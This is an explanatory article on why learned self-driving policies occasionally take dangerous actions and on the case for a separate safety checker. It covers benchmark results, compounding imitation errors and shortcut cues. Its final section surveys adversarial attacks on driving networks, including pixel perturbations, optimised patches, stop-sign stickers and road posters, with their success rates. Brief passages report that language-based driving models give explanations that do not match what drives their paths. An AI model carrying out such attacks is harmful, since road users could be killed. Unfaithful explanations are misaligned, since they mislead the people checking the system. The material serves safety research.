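# Rare dangerous actions in learned driving policies, and the case for a separate safety check

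## How driving policies are learned, and why rare errors matter

A learned driving policy is a computer model that takes in camera images and other sensor readings several times a second and outputs either a planned path for the next few seconds or direct commands for steering, throttle and brake. Engineers fit the model to data instead of programming its behaviour by hand. The data may be recordings of good driving or the results of the model's own attempts in a simulator. Such policies handle most traffic well but occasionally produce a dangerous action, meaning a command or planned path that would cause a crash, or make one unavoidable, if the car carried it out. Researchers disagree about the remedy. Some want a separate component that checks each action against explicit rules before the car executes it. Others want that component to learn from data too, and others would focus on improving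 the policy itself.

### Inputs, outputs and types of policy

CARLA, an open-source simulator for testing driving policies, has a public leaderboard whose rules illustrate the inputs a policy typically receives. Under the *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, a policy may use up to eight cameras, two lidars (laser scanners that measure distance), four radars, a satellite positioning receiver, a motion sensor and a speedometer. It also receives a route as a list of points, which can be hundreds of metres apart, each with a coarse instruction such as turning left at the intersection. The policy must determine the car's lane position, its speed, the gap to the car ahead and when to yield. It usually outputs a short series of waypoints, the positions the car should reach over the next few seconds, which a simple controller converts into steering and pedal commands. Some policies output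 these commands directly.

Older systems split driving into hand-built stages. A perception stage lists the vehicles, pedestrians and lane markings around the car, a prediction stage estimates where other road users will move, and a planning stage picks a path between them. Engineers can read what passes from one stage to the next, which makes faults easier to trace. But if the perception stage misses a pedestrian, the later stages won't account for that person either.

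An end-to-end policy replaces this chain with one network, and engineers train the whole network at once to improve the final output. Some of these networks still have recognisable parts. UniAD, which uses six cameras, has components for perception and prediction, but training adjusts them together with the planner. This prevents hand-designed boundaries between stages from discarding information the planner could have used, but it also means that a bad path may not originate in any single stage.

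A vision-language-action model is a driving policy built on a model that reads images and produces text. SimLingo, a widely used example, takes the picture from one front camera, can write a sentence or two about the scene, and then outputs waypoints. The text may not be the reasoning behind the driving. In *BLUE*, Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran SimLingo with and without its text on 220 simulated routes, repeating each route. They found that the text improved the driving on 14.5% of the routes, worsened it on 23.6%, and had no clear effect on the rest.

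### Learning from an expert and learning from reward

In imitation learning, an expert drives while a computer records the sensor data and the expert's actions. Training then adjusts a network until its output, given the same sensor data, is close to what the expert did. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Bench2Drive*, published a training set of this kind with 2 million frames from 10,000 short clips in CARLA. Their expert was itself a program, and they kept only the drives in which it broke no traffic rule. That is sensible, but it leaves the policy with few examples of how to recover from mistakes, so a small error can carry the car into a position that the data hardly covers, where another error is more likely. Driving data also contains far more ordinary driving than eventful moments. According to Jia and colleagues, the car simply drives straight in about 75% of the clips in nuScenes,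 a widely used set of real recordings.

In reinforcement learning, the policy drives and a formula scores the result, for example by adding points for progress and deducting many for a collision. Training adjusts the network to make actions that led to high scores more likely. Unlike imitation, this trains the policy on its own mistakes. Because those mistakes include crashes, training mostly takes place in a simulator, and the result depends on how closely the simulated traffic resembles real traffic and how well the formula reflects what people want on the road. Both methods are weak on rare situations because they optimise an average. A situation that makes up one millionth of the training data has about one millionth of the influence on the network, unless engineers deliberately give it more weight.

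### Unfamiliar and manipulated inputs

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a policy was trained on and those it encounters. Appearance may differ, as when a deer crosses where the training data had only pedestrians. The layout may differ, as when a car is parked at an odd angle or roadworks lack the usual warning sign. Other road users may also behave differently, such as by walking along the lane instead of across it. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) provides simulated test routes built around all three kinds of shift. Sensor faults also cause distribution shift, since mud on a lens or a misaligned lidar changes the input even on a familiar street.

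In figures included with CARLA's *release 0.8.2* (2018), an early reinforcement learning policy hit another car every 0.24 km on average under its training conditions, and every 0.12 km in a town it had not trained in. Policies have improved enormously since then, but they still perform worse in unfamiliar surroundings.

An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input, or to the scene itself, that someone chooses in order to make the policy err, such as a faint pattern in the pixels of a camera image or a sticker on a road sign. This deliberate choice distinguishes it from distribution shift. Tests under randomly drawn conditions can estimate how often mud or a stray deer causes errors, but an attacker searches for an input that causes one, however rarely that input occurs in ordinary traffic.

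### Where a checker sits

A checker is a separate component that tests each action the policy proposes and can change or reject it before it reaches the car's steering and brakes. If the checker rejects an action, the car carries out a fallback instead, such as braking to a stop.

Suppose a policy outputs a plan to hold 50 km/h in a lane where a lorry has stopped 30 metres ahead. A checker that has the lorry's position can compute that the planned path runs through the lorry, and reject the path. Hard braking on a dry road stops a car from that speed in about 14 metres, so braking as a fallback can still prevent a collision if it starts at once.

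The checker can fail in three ways. It may let a dangerous action through, which is called a missed hazard. It may also brake when it doesn't need to, such as for a lorry standing safely in the next lane. This is a false intervention, and the hard stop risks a collision from behind. Finally, the policy and the checker may both fail for the same reason, which is called a common-cause failure. For example, if they share a camera and low sun blinds it, neither detects the lorry. The checker's test can consist of written rules or be learned from data, and there are arguments for each approach.

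### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

The easiest way to test a policy is to replay recordings. In this open-loop test, the policy receives recorded sensor data and proposes a path, and the tester measures how far that path is from the one the recorded driver took. The proposed path doesn't affect the next image. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions change what it sees next. If it drifts left, the next image shows the road from further left, and other traffic may react. The CARLA simulator allows closed-loop testing without danger by generating the sensor data and traffic as the policy drives.

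Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank policies differently. In Jia and colleagues' results, UniAD's proposed positions were on average 0.73 metres from the recorded ones, while those of DriveAdapter, another end-to-end policy, were 1.01 metres away. In closed loop, however, DriveAdapter completed 31% of the routes without fault and UniAD under 10%. Jia and colleagues also note that a small network given only the car's own recent motion, with no camera input, had reached open-loop errors on nuScenes similar to those of elaborate camera-based policies. The same design did badly in open loop on Jia and colleagues' more varied routes and completed none of them in closed loop.

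Bench2Drive, their closed-loop test, consists of 220 routes of about 150 metres, five for each of 44 traffic situations. It yields two measures. The Success Rate is the share of routes that the policy finishes in time and without breaking a rule. The Driving Score gives partial credit. For each route it multiplies the percentage completed by a penalty factor for every infraction, and then averages over all routes:

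Driving Score = average over routes of (percentage completed × product of penalty factors)

CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* multiplies a policy's route completion by 0.50 for each collision with a pedestrian, 0.60 for each collision with another vehicle and 0.70 for each red light it runs. A policy that completes 90% of a route scores 90 with no infractions, 63 (90 × 0.7) if it runs one red light, and 44.1 (90 × 0.7 × 0.7) if it runs two.

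Gerstenecker and colleagues combine the two measures in a harmonic mean, which is twice their product divided by their sum. SimLingo reached a Driving Score of 82.6 and a Success Rate of 79.3% on their familiar routes, so its harmonic mean is 2 × 82.6 × 79.3 / (82.6 + 79.3) = 80.9. When the two values are far apart, the harmonic mean is closer to the lower one, so a policy cannot make up for many failed routes with partial credit.

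Such scores depend on the conventions used to calculate them. CARLA later stopped multiplying penalties because participants had found that a policy could score higher by ending a route early than by finishing it. Under the newer formula, the policy that ran two red lights gets 50 instead of 44.1 for the same driving.

### Why a good average is weak evidence about rare harm

A policy could drive 219 of the 220 routes perfectly, then hit a pedestrian on the last one and still complete it. That route would score 50, but the overall Driving Score would be 99.8 and the Success Rate 99.5%, both far above anything on the current tables, for a policy that hit a pedestrian within 33 kilometres of driving. Real policies are not near that level even in simulation. BLUE, the best of those that Ling and colleagues compared, has a Driving Score of 90.6 but a Success Rate of 76.2%, so almost a quarter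 of the routes still ended in an infraction or a failure to arrive in time.

Even a perfect run would settle less than it seems to. How much less follows from a short piece of statistics known as the rule of three. Let *p* be the probability of some event, say a fatal crash, in any one mile, and suppose that *p* is the same in every mile and that the miles are independent of one another. The probability of driving *n* miles without the event is then

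(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The upper bound on *p* at 95% confidence is the value at which a clean record would occur 5% of the time, since any higher rate would produce one less often. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so the bound is *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Medical researchers apply the same rule to side effects that did not occur in a trial, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* presents it with a reminder that zero detected events do not prove a treatment harmless.

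The same calculation with routes instead of miles gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 3/220, or 1.4%, after 220 clean routes. A policy with a perfect score on Bench2Drive could therefore still fail in about one such situation in 73. Even this bound assumes that the routes are a random sample of such situations, but they are a fixed list.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock that the field still cites, calculates how far autonomous cars must drive on real roads to demonstrate their safety. American drivers in 2013 had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, autonomous cars must together drive *n* = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) miles without a death, which is about 275 million. The rule of three gives the same figure by dividing 3 by 1.09 per 100 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving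 day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Less severe events are more frequent, so their rates can be bounded with fewer miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock's human benchmarks are 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The failure-free distance needed to bound a vehicle's rate at these levels falls to 3.9 million miles for injuries and 1.6 million miles for crashes.

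The 275 million miles is a minimum. A policy exactly as safe as the average human would have an expected three deaths over that distance, and only a 5% chance of none. To have an even chance of completing it without a death, a policy needs a true fatality rate about a quarter of the human one. If one death occurs, the 3 in the rule becomes roughly 4.7 and the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that, for a car with a fatality rate 20% below the human one, a test with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement needs about 11 billion miles.

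RAND's calculation assumes that nobody knew anything about the car before its first mile. Bayesian methods can justify fewer test miles by counting earlier evidence, such as engineering analysis or simulation. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) takes this approach, with deliberately pessimistic assumptions about whatever the earlier evidence leaves open. If no deaths have occurred, its method needs substantially fewer miles than RAND's to reach high confidence. Once deaths occur, those pessimistic assumptions can push the requirement above RAND's. The reduction is also only as reliable as the earlier evidence, and for a learned policy much of that evidence comes from simulated tests like the ones above.

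Both calculations also assume that the car stays the same. Developers retrain their policies often, and miles driven with last year's network are evidence about this year's only to the extent that the two behave alike in the rare situations where people die. The bound applies to the whole car, so 275 million miles without a fatality establish the same fatality rate whether or not the car has a checker. If it does have one, it would be unclear from those miles whether the policy or the checker prevented the crashes.

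## How unfamiliar inputs multiply dangerous actions

Take an invented example. A learned driving policy produces one dangerous action per 100 million miles on roads like those in its training data, and one per 10,000 miles in unfamiliar situations. Only 0.1% of its miles are unfamiliar. Its overall rate per mile is then

0.999 × 10⁻⁸ + 0.001 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁷

This is eleven times the rate on familiar roads, and about 91% of the dangerous actions happen in the 0.1% of miles that are unfamiliar. Halving the error rate on familiar roads would cut the total by less than 5%, while halving it in unfamiliar situations would cut it by 45%. If the share of unfamiliar miles doubled, perhaps because the cars began serving a new city, the total would nearly double even if the policy didn't change.

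Benchmark results can similarly hide concentrated failures. *DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) examines the scores of DiffusionDrive, an end-to-end policy, on NAVSIM, a benchmark of complex urban scenes. NAVSIM gives a scene zero points if the planned path hits a moving road user, leaves the drivable area or departs from the instructed direction. DiffusionDrive averaged 88.1 out of 100 but scored zero in 653 of 12,146 scenes, or 5.4%, and those scenes account for almost half of the points it lost. The 5.4% is not a crash rate for ordinary roads. Sural and Rajkumar also remark that end-to-end policies fail even in common situations that simple rule-based planners handle.

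Several mechanisms can make a policy much worse in unfamiliar situations. One of them starts with the policy's own small errors.

### Compounding errors

A policy trained by imitation can cause its own distribution shift by drifting into positions that its training data hardly covers.

To see how much this can cost, consider a trip of *T* decisions. Let ε be the probability that the policy's action differs from the expert's in the situations the expert encounters, and count each differing action as one mistake. In the worst case the policy never recovers, so every decision after the first mistake is a mistake too. The first mistake falls on any particular decision with a probability of at most ε. If it falls on the first decision it spoils all *T* of them, if on the second it spoils *T* − 1, and so on. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most

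ε × (*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) = ε*T*(*T* + 1)/2

which grows with the square of the trip's length. If ε is only an average and mistakes are more likely early in the trip, the sum can be about twice as large. That gives the general bound of ε*T*², which Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010.

Suppose that *T* is 600 decisions, or one minute at ten decisions a second, and ε is 1 in 10,000. If each mistake affected only its own decision, the expected number of mistakes would be ε*T* = 0.06. If mistakes compound, the upper bound is ε*T*² = 36. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an exact formula for a prediction problem in which mistakes persist. With these values, the formula gives an average of 17.3 mistakes, nearly 300 times the figure without compounding. That average is misleading because about 94% of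 such minutes contain no mistakes and the rest contain hundreds. A mistake here is any departure from the expert's action, and many departures are harmless.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Engineers first train a policy on the expert's driving. They then let the policy drive, record the situations it gets into, and ask the expert for the right action in each. They add these answers to the data, retrain, and repeat. This gives the policy examples of how to recover from its own errors.

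The guarantee for DAgger depends on *u*, the largest extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Suppose the expert replaces the policy for the last decision of a trip, then for the last two, and so on until the expert drives the whole trip. Each of these *T* changes affects the expected cost by at most *u* times the chance that the policy chooses a wrong action at that point. The policy's expected cost therefore exceeds the expert's by at most *u*ε*T*, where ε now refers to the situations that the policy itself reaches.

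If the expert needs two seconds to bring the car back to normal, *u* is at most 20, and for the same ε the bound falls from 36 to 1.2. If recovery is impossible, *u* can be as large as *T* and the bound returns to 36. DAgger is therefore less useful against dangerous actions that make a crash unavoidable. It can train a policy to return from the edge of the lane, but when the car is too close to a stopped lorry, even the expert can't prevent a collision. The expert's answers are also easier to collect in a simulator, where the expert can be a program, than on a road, where a human would have to let the policy drive into dangerous situations.

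Quadratic growth isn't inevitable, even without interactive correction. In the older analysis, training on *n* recorded trips guarantees an error per decision, ε, of order 1/*n*, however long the trips are. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the chance of any mistake on the whole trip can be of order 1/*n*. Since one mistake can spoil at most *T* decisions, the expected loss then grows with *T* rather than *T*².

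Their result requires training with the logarithmic loss, a penalty that rises steeply as the policy assigns a lower probability to the expert's action. A single network must make all the decisions and be able to reproduce the expert. The expert must also always act the same way in the same situation. Human drivers vary, and Foster and colleagues found that when the expert varies, quadratic growth can return unless mistakes are easy to correct. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make imitation worse.

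The bounds above are useless for continuous actions if every difference from the expert counts as a mistake, because ε is then close to 1. A policy that chooses between a few buttons can match the expert exactly most of the time, but a steering angle will nearly always differ in some decimal place. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, therefore measured the size of the errors. They constructed control problems in which the error during execution grows at least in proportion to 1.05ᵀ until it reaches a ceiling, even though the controlled system damps disturbances and both expert and policy react smoothly. Leaving constants aside, an error of one ten-thousandth would grow to about 1 within 190 decisions, or 19 seconds at ten decisions a second. If the system doesn't damp disturbances, the factor can be 2ᵀ, and no method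 that learns only from recordings avoids this growth in every case.

The proof uses two systems that look identical in the recordings because the expert never leaves a narrow line. Away from that line, the systems respond differently to the same correction. A smooth policy that copies the expert on the line will amplify errors away from it in at least one of the two systems. Low error on recorded data therefore cannot guarantee stable driving. The result doesn't imply that real cars diverge at this rate, because Simchowitz and colleagues designed these problems to be hard. When they trained a policy on one of the problems, its error when it controlled the system rose during training, while its error on held-out recordings fell.

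Simchowitz and colleagues proved that ordinary imitation avoids exponential growth if the recordings are sufficiently spread out around the expert's path, for example because someone added small random disturbances while collecting them. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies such data together with action chunking, in which a policy outputs several actions at once and executes them before using a new observation.

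In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) attributed part of the benefit of action chunking to the use of older observations, which the policy's own errors have had less time to affect. On 90 simulated robot-arm tasks, the success rate was 68.9% for a policy that chose one action at a time, 89.2% with action chunking, and 94.0% with single actions based on a delayed observation. Such a delay is less of a problem for a robot arm opening a drawer than for a car, which travels 7 metres in half a second at 50 km/h. A pedestrian may have stepped into the road in that time.

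Lazzati and colleagues also found that the worst-case growth is quadratic, not exponential, if each action directly sets the robot's next position. A policy that outputs waypoints is closer to this case than one that outputs pedal commands, as long as the controller follows the waypoints accurately.

### Misleading cues

A policy can match the expert's recorded actions for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera that films both the road and a dashboard lamp that lights up whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on these recordings can predict braking well from the lamp alone. But when the network is driving, the lamp stays off until the network brakes, so the network never gets the signal it relies on, and the car hits a pedestrian for whom the human driver would have stopped. If the dashboard is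 covered during training, the same network has to learn to brake for the pedestrian.

Mistaking something that merely accompanies the expert's action for its cause is called causal confusion. The car's own recent motion can mislead a policy in the same way as the lamp. If the driver in a recording changes what the pedals are doing in one frame out of 200, a network that always repeats the previous action is right in 99.5% of the frames, but wrong in every frame where braking begins. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) addresses the related inertia problem, in which a car that has stopped tends not to start again, because a stationary car in the recordings is usually still stationary a moment later.

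De Haan and colleagues reproduce a driving comparison by Wang and colleagues that shows the effect. Wang's group trained two identical networks in the video game GTA V, one with the car's past positions as an input and one without. The network with this history did better in the open-loop test, where it predicted the expert's actions in held-out recordings more accurately. In the closed-loop test, where it drove the car, it went about half as far as the other network and averaged 6.49 collisions against 3.38, although the number of collisions varied widely for both.

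To find the true causes, de Haan and colleagues trained a network with different subsets of its inputs hidden, then used trial runs or questions to an expert to find which subset worked best. *Fighting Copycat Agents* objects that they demonstrated this only in simplified environments, to which they had added the misleading cue themselves. The number of subsets also grows as 2ⁿ for *n* possible causes, and a camera image contains many possible causes.

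Newer policies still have access to such shortcuts. In the NAVSIM results that Sural and Rajkumar list, a small network that receives only the car's own motion, without camera or lidar data, scores 93.0 out of 100 for avoiding collisions, while holding the current velocity scores 68.0. The current motion therefore carries a lot of information about what the recorded driver was about to do. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) attributes the shortcut to the usual design of end-to-end planners, which feeds the car's speed and motion directly into planning. It proposes a separate branch that plans from the scene alone.

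*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which severely corrupted camera images hardly changed a planner's output, while altered speed readings changed it a lot. It points out that these results don't show whether the network failed to extract the hazard from the image or represented the hazard but didn't use it to choose an action. More accurate perception would help only in the first case.

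A vision-language-action model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show which cue it used. In *BLUE*, text had no clear effect on most of SimLingo's routes. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) tested this more directly by giving two other models contradictory reasons for the same scene, including reasons to brake hard, turn and accelerate. The planned paths stayed nearly identical as long as the models had either the camera images or the car's recent motion. OpenREAD responded slightly to the text once its images were removed, while Alpamayo-1.5 didn't respond measurably in any condition. A sentence about a pedestrian therefore isn't evidence that the pedestrian influenced the path. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, warns that such explanations can hide the actual mechanism, and that overall scores don't reveal shortcuts either.

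### The same route with one thing changed

Fail2Drive, which Gerstenecker and colleagues published in April 2026, measures how much a policy's performance drops when one specific aspect of a situation changes. It consists of 100 pairs of short CARLA routes, with the same location and traffic within each pair. One route contains either a standard CARLA situation or just the ordinary road, and the other adds an unfamiliar element from one of 17 scenario classes. The routes average 219 metres, so the cause of a failure is usually clear. The rules forbid training on these scenarios.

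Gerstenecker and colleagues ran seven learned policies on every route with three random seeds. Six drove from sensor data. The seventh, PlanT 2.0, received the exact positions of objects from the simulator. For comparison, they ran PDMLite-F2D, a planner with hand-written rules that uses the simulator's exact data too.

| Policy | Success Rate, familiar | Success Rate, changed | Relative drop in Success Rate | Relative drop in harmonic mean |
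|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% | 9.1% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% | 17.6% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% | 7.7% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% | 15.1% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% | 23.1% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% | 16.5% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% | 25.0% |
| PDMLite-F2D (rules) | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% | 1.7% |

The seven learned policies' Success Rate fell by an average of 22.8% and their harmonic mean by 16.3%, both relative to their starting values. SimLingo lost 30.6% of its starting Success Rate, and its share of failed routes rose from 20.7% to 45.0%. Orion's drop was small, but it already failed almost half of the familiar routes.

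To examine the causes, Gerstenecker and colleagues used the four policies with a harmonic mean above 70 on the familiar routes: HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0. Some of the clearest shortcuts appeared at construction sites. TransFuser++ fell from a harmonic mean of 33.15 to zero when the large warning sign was missing, and PlanT 2.0 fell from 100 to zero when the sign remained but the traffic cones were missing. The construction site still blocked the lane in both cases. PlanT 2.0 was given the exact positions of the remaining objects, so perception errors can't explain its failure.

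Unfamiliar kinds of obstacles gave similar results. All four policies failed to avoid them reliably, with harmonic means between 11.4 and 22.8, even when the obstacle was large and plainly visible. In one recorded failure, TransFuser++, which combines cameras with lidar, detected no object where the obstacle's shape stands out in the lidar data. Many of the obstacles came from the same collection of 3D models as CARLA's standard objects, so Gerstenecker and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar arrangement mattered more than unfamiliar textures.

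### Definite output for unfamiliar input

A network that outputs waypoints will output them for any image, even pure noise. Training adjusts its output on the training data but doesn't determine what it should output for images very unlike that data. Unless engineers add a way to signal uncertainty, the path for a strange scene has the same form as the path for an ordinary one. An object classifier has a similar limitation. If it has no category for crocodiles, it must put a crocodile in another category or treat it as background.

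When animals crossed the road in Fail2Drive, HiP-AD and TransFuser++ were more likely to respond correctly to those with long, upright legs, such as deer and zebras, and often misclassified or ignored pigs and crocodiles. On the routes with a badly parked car, both policies often predicted the orientation that parked cars normally have in CARLA, whichever way the car actually faced, though they sometimes avoided the car anyway.

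The most extreme test placed a wall across the road, and in four cases out of five the wall carried a full-size picture of a road. The harmonic mean of all four policies fell from around 100 to zero. SimLingo adjusted its planned path to the road in the picture and identified a vehicle in it. Lidar easily detects a wall, whatever is printed on it. TransFuser++ uses lidar but did not react to the wall either, so a second sensor only helps if the policy has learned to act on its measurements.

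SimLingo also described things that were not there. On routes where pedestrians walked along the lane ahead, its text often said it was following a car or cyclist. Such descriptions fit the vocabulary of its training data better than the scene. Gerstenecker and colleagues did not measure how certain the networks were, so these cases show only that the output was specific and wrong. Separate detectors try to warn when an input is unfamiliar.

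### Driving on where the car should stop

The four policies' scores fell most in scenarios that needed a manoeuvre their training data rarely or never showed. In these scenarios, their harmonic mean fell by 53.6% on average. Gerstenecker and colleagues observed that the policies typically kept following the lane when they should have stopped or waited. Imitation plausibly explains this, since following the lane is the most common behaviour in the data and CARLA's standard obstacles leave a way past.

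On some routes, trucks, vans or hay bales blocked the entire road, and the car had to wait 60 seconds until they disappeared. PlanT 2.0 had the exact position of every object but lost 69.5% of its harmonic mean, more than any of the others. TransFuser++ did best but still lost 26.7%. In one of its failures, it correctly detected a vehicle across the road, planned to continue at full speed, and crashed. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* describes this kind of gap between perception and action. A checker that used the same detection could have rejected the plan.

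Pedestrians walking in the lane require a less drastic response, since the car can follow at a safe distance or overtake when there is room. SimLingo slowed down but collided on 87% of these routes, and its harmonic mean fell from 98.50 to 19.68. The policies often came too close to pedestrians and hit them when the pedestrians paused. The policies had learned to follow vehicles but did not apply this to people on foot.

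Changes in appearance did much less damage when the correct response was the usual one of slowing down or stopping, with an average drop of 7.2%. Snow, stickers or other textures on stop signs did not affect three of the four policies. SimLingo's stop-sign infractions rose from 6% to 33% of the scenarios, but mainly because it stopped too far before the line, which CARLA also penalises. But when the correct response was to steer around something unusual, the four policies' average drop was 33.6%.

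Fail2Drive also tests whether policies react unnecessarily to things such as construction equipment beside the road or a crowd on the pavement. Most policies coped well, and HiP-AD scored slightly higher than on the familiar routes. PlanT 2.0's score, however, fell by 13.7%. It swerved widely around a mailbox on the centre line, placed roughly where a traffic cone would be at a construction site, and risked hitting other vehicles. The same shortcut can therefore make a policy ignore a real obstruction and swerve around a harmless object.

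### What the rule-based planner's score can support

PDMLite-F2D lost only 1.7% of its harmonic mean, compared with 25.0% for PlanT 2.0, although both used exact data from the simulator. This shows that the new routes were solvable and that perfect perception is not enough if the learned planner has the wrong associations.

This result is weaker evidence that rules generalise better than learning. Gerstenecker and colleagues extended the planner's rules to handle the new scenarios, while the learned policies had never encountered them. The planner also never had to find a wall or a crocodile in a camera image. A rule-based checker in a real car would have to work from sensor data, and it would encounter situations that the people who wrote its rules had not anticipated.

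CARLA's images and traffic only approximate real ones, and Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that their results transfer directly to the road. They argue that robustness in the simulator is necessary but not sufficient for robustness in reality. The 100 pairs are spread over 17 classes, an average of about six per class, so the results for a single class depend on very few places. Developers have since run newer policies and a checker on the same routes.

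The benchmark also can't supply the numbers for the invented example at the start. Its designers chose the unfamiliar situations because they expected them to be difficult, so the benchmark doesn't show how often such situations occur. The failure rate rises from 20.7% on familiar routes to 45.0% on unfamiliar ones, far less than the 10,000-fold difference in the example, but most of the familiar routes also present a hazard within a few hundred metres. On an ordinary road the familiar error rate would be much lower, so the ratio could be much higher.

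## How deliberate manipulation produces dangerous actions

Rarity limits the harm from unfamiliar inputs that arise by chance, but an attacker can make them common. In the invented example above, unfamiliar situations made up only 0.1% of the miles. An attacker who knows of one that makes the policy fail can recreate it at a busy junction, where every passing car that uses the policy will encounter it.

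### Average loss and worst-case loss

Let *x* be the policy's input in some situation, π(*x*) the action it chooses, and ℓ a loss that is 1 if the action is dangerous and 0 if it isn't. Ordinary tests estimate the average loss over the situations a car encounters:

E[ℓ(π(*x*))]

Now let *S* be the set of changes an attacker is able to make, such as altering each pixel by up to 3% or putting a poster on the back of a van. The worst-case loss is

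E[max over δ in *S* of ℓ(π(*x* + δ))]

This formula still averages over situations, but in each one the attacker picks the most harmful change δ. Suppose that one in a million of the permitted changes to a particular image causes a dangerous action. The expected loss for that image is 0.000001 if the change is random, but the loss is 1 if the attacker chooses it. A low average loss over random changes therefore doesn't limit the worst-case loss. Real attackers may do less damage than the formula allows, because they first have to find the harmful change.

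*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes natural variables, such as the weather, which hardly depend on how the car drives, from adversarial variables, which depend on it strongly. Retraining a policy to fix its errors in rain doesn't change the rain, but when developers fix a weakness that an attacker has exploited, the attacker can search for a new one.

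### Why a small change can move the output far

If a score is a weighted sum of *n* pixel values, with weights that all have size *w* but differ in sign, random changes of at most ε to each value mostly cancel out, and the score typically moves by about ε*w*√*n*. An attacker can instead change each value by ε in the direction that matches the sign of its weight. The effects then add up, and the score moves by ε*wn*, which is √*n* times as far. A one-megapixel colour image has 3 million values, so the factor is about 1,700. A neural network is not a weighted sum, but it behaves roughly like one for small changes to a given image, and an attacker with access to the network can calculate the weights.

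In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four end-to-end planners that score a set of candidate paths, in one case 16,384, and output the path with the highest score. When a safe and an unsafe path have similar scores, a small disturbance can reverse their order and switch the car to a completely different path.

Bouzidi and colleagues tried two kinds of attack on NAVSIM scenes. One changed the front camera's pixels by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, which a person would hardly notice. The other inserted the same patch into the images of nearby vehicles in every scene. The table gives the share of scenes in which the planned path led to an at-fault collision. The two tests used different samples of scenes, so their collision rates without an attack differ.

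| Planner | Pixel test, unaltered | Pixel test, attacked | Patch test, unaltered | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% | 50.7% | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% | 45.0% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% | 25.8% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

The optimised patch raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate tenfold, while a random patch made little difference to any planner. The direction of a change mattered more than how much it disturbed the network. An attack designed to distort DiffusionDrive's internal image features as much as possible left its collision rate at 1.0%. GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense already score each candidate for collision risk, but they compute that score from the same manipulated image.

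These results assume an attacker with full access to the network. Bouzidi and colleagues also inserted the patches digitally instead of printing them. NAVSIM doesn't generate new images as the car moves, so a planner couldn't correct a bad path half a second later. The researchers recommend a separate safety filter after path selection, but it would help only if the manipulation didn't mislead it as well.

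An attacker can sometimes reuse one calculation across images. *UniAda* (2026) describes a single digital pattern that disturbs both steering and acceleration whatever the camera shows. On three end-to-end systems, it caused steering errors 2.9 to 8.6 degrees larger than the closest earlier method did.

### Signs, road surfaces and false obstacles

Early work targeted single components of the car. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a sign classifier misread it in 84.8% of the video frames recorded from a moving vehicle. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed speed-limit signs consistently fooled one commercial car's sign recognition in real driving. Nassi and colleagues (2020) projected images of people and road signs, which commercial driver-assistance systems treated as real. Sato and colleagues (2021)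 designed road patches that looked like dirt and, in simulation, made the lane-centring function of OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, steer the car out of its lane.

Newer road-surface attacks make a detector report objects that don't exist. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) reports that a poster on the road succeeded 91% of the time against BEVDet and 82.6% against BEVFormer, two networks that locate objects in three dimensions from camera images. That poster had a conspicuous abstract pattern. The paper also introduces a poster that looks like ordinary road markings or wear. It is less effective, but people are less likely to remove it.

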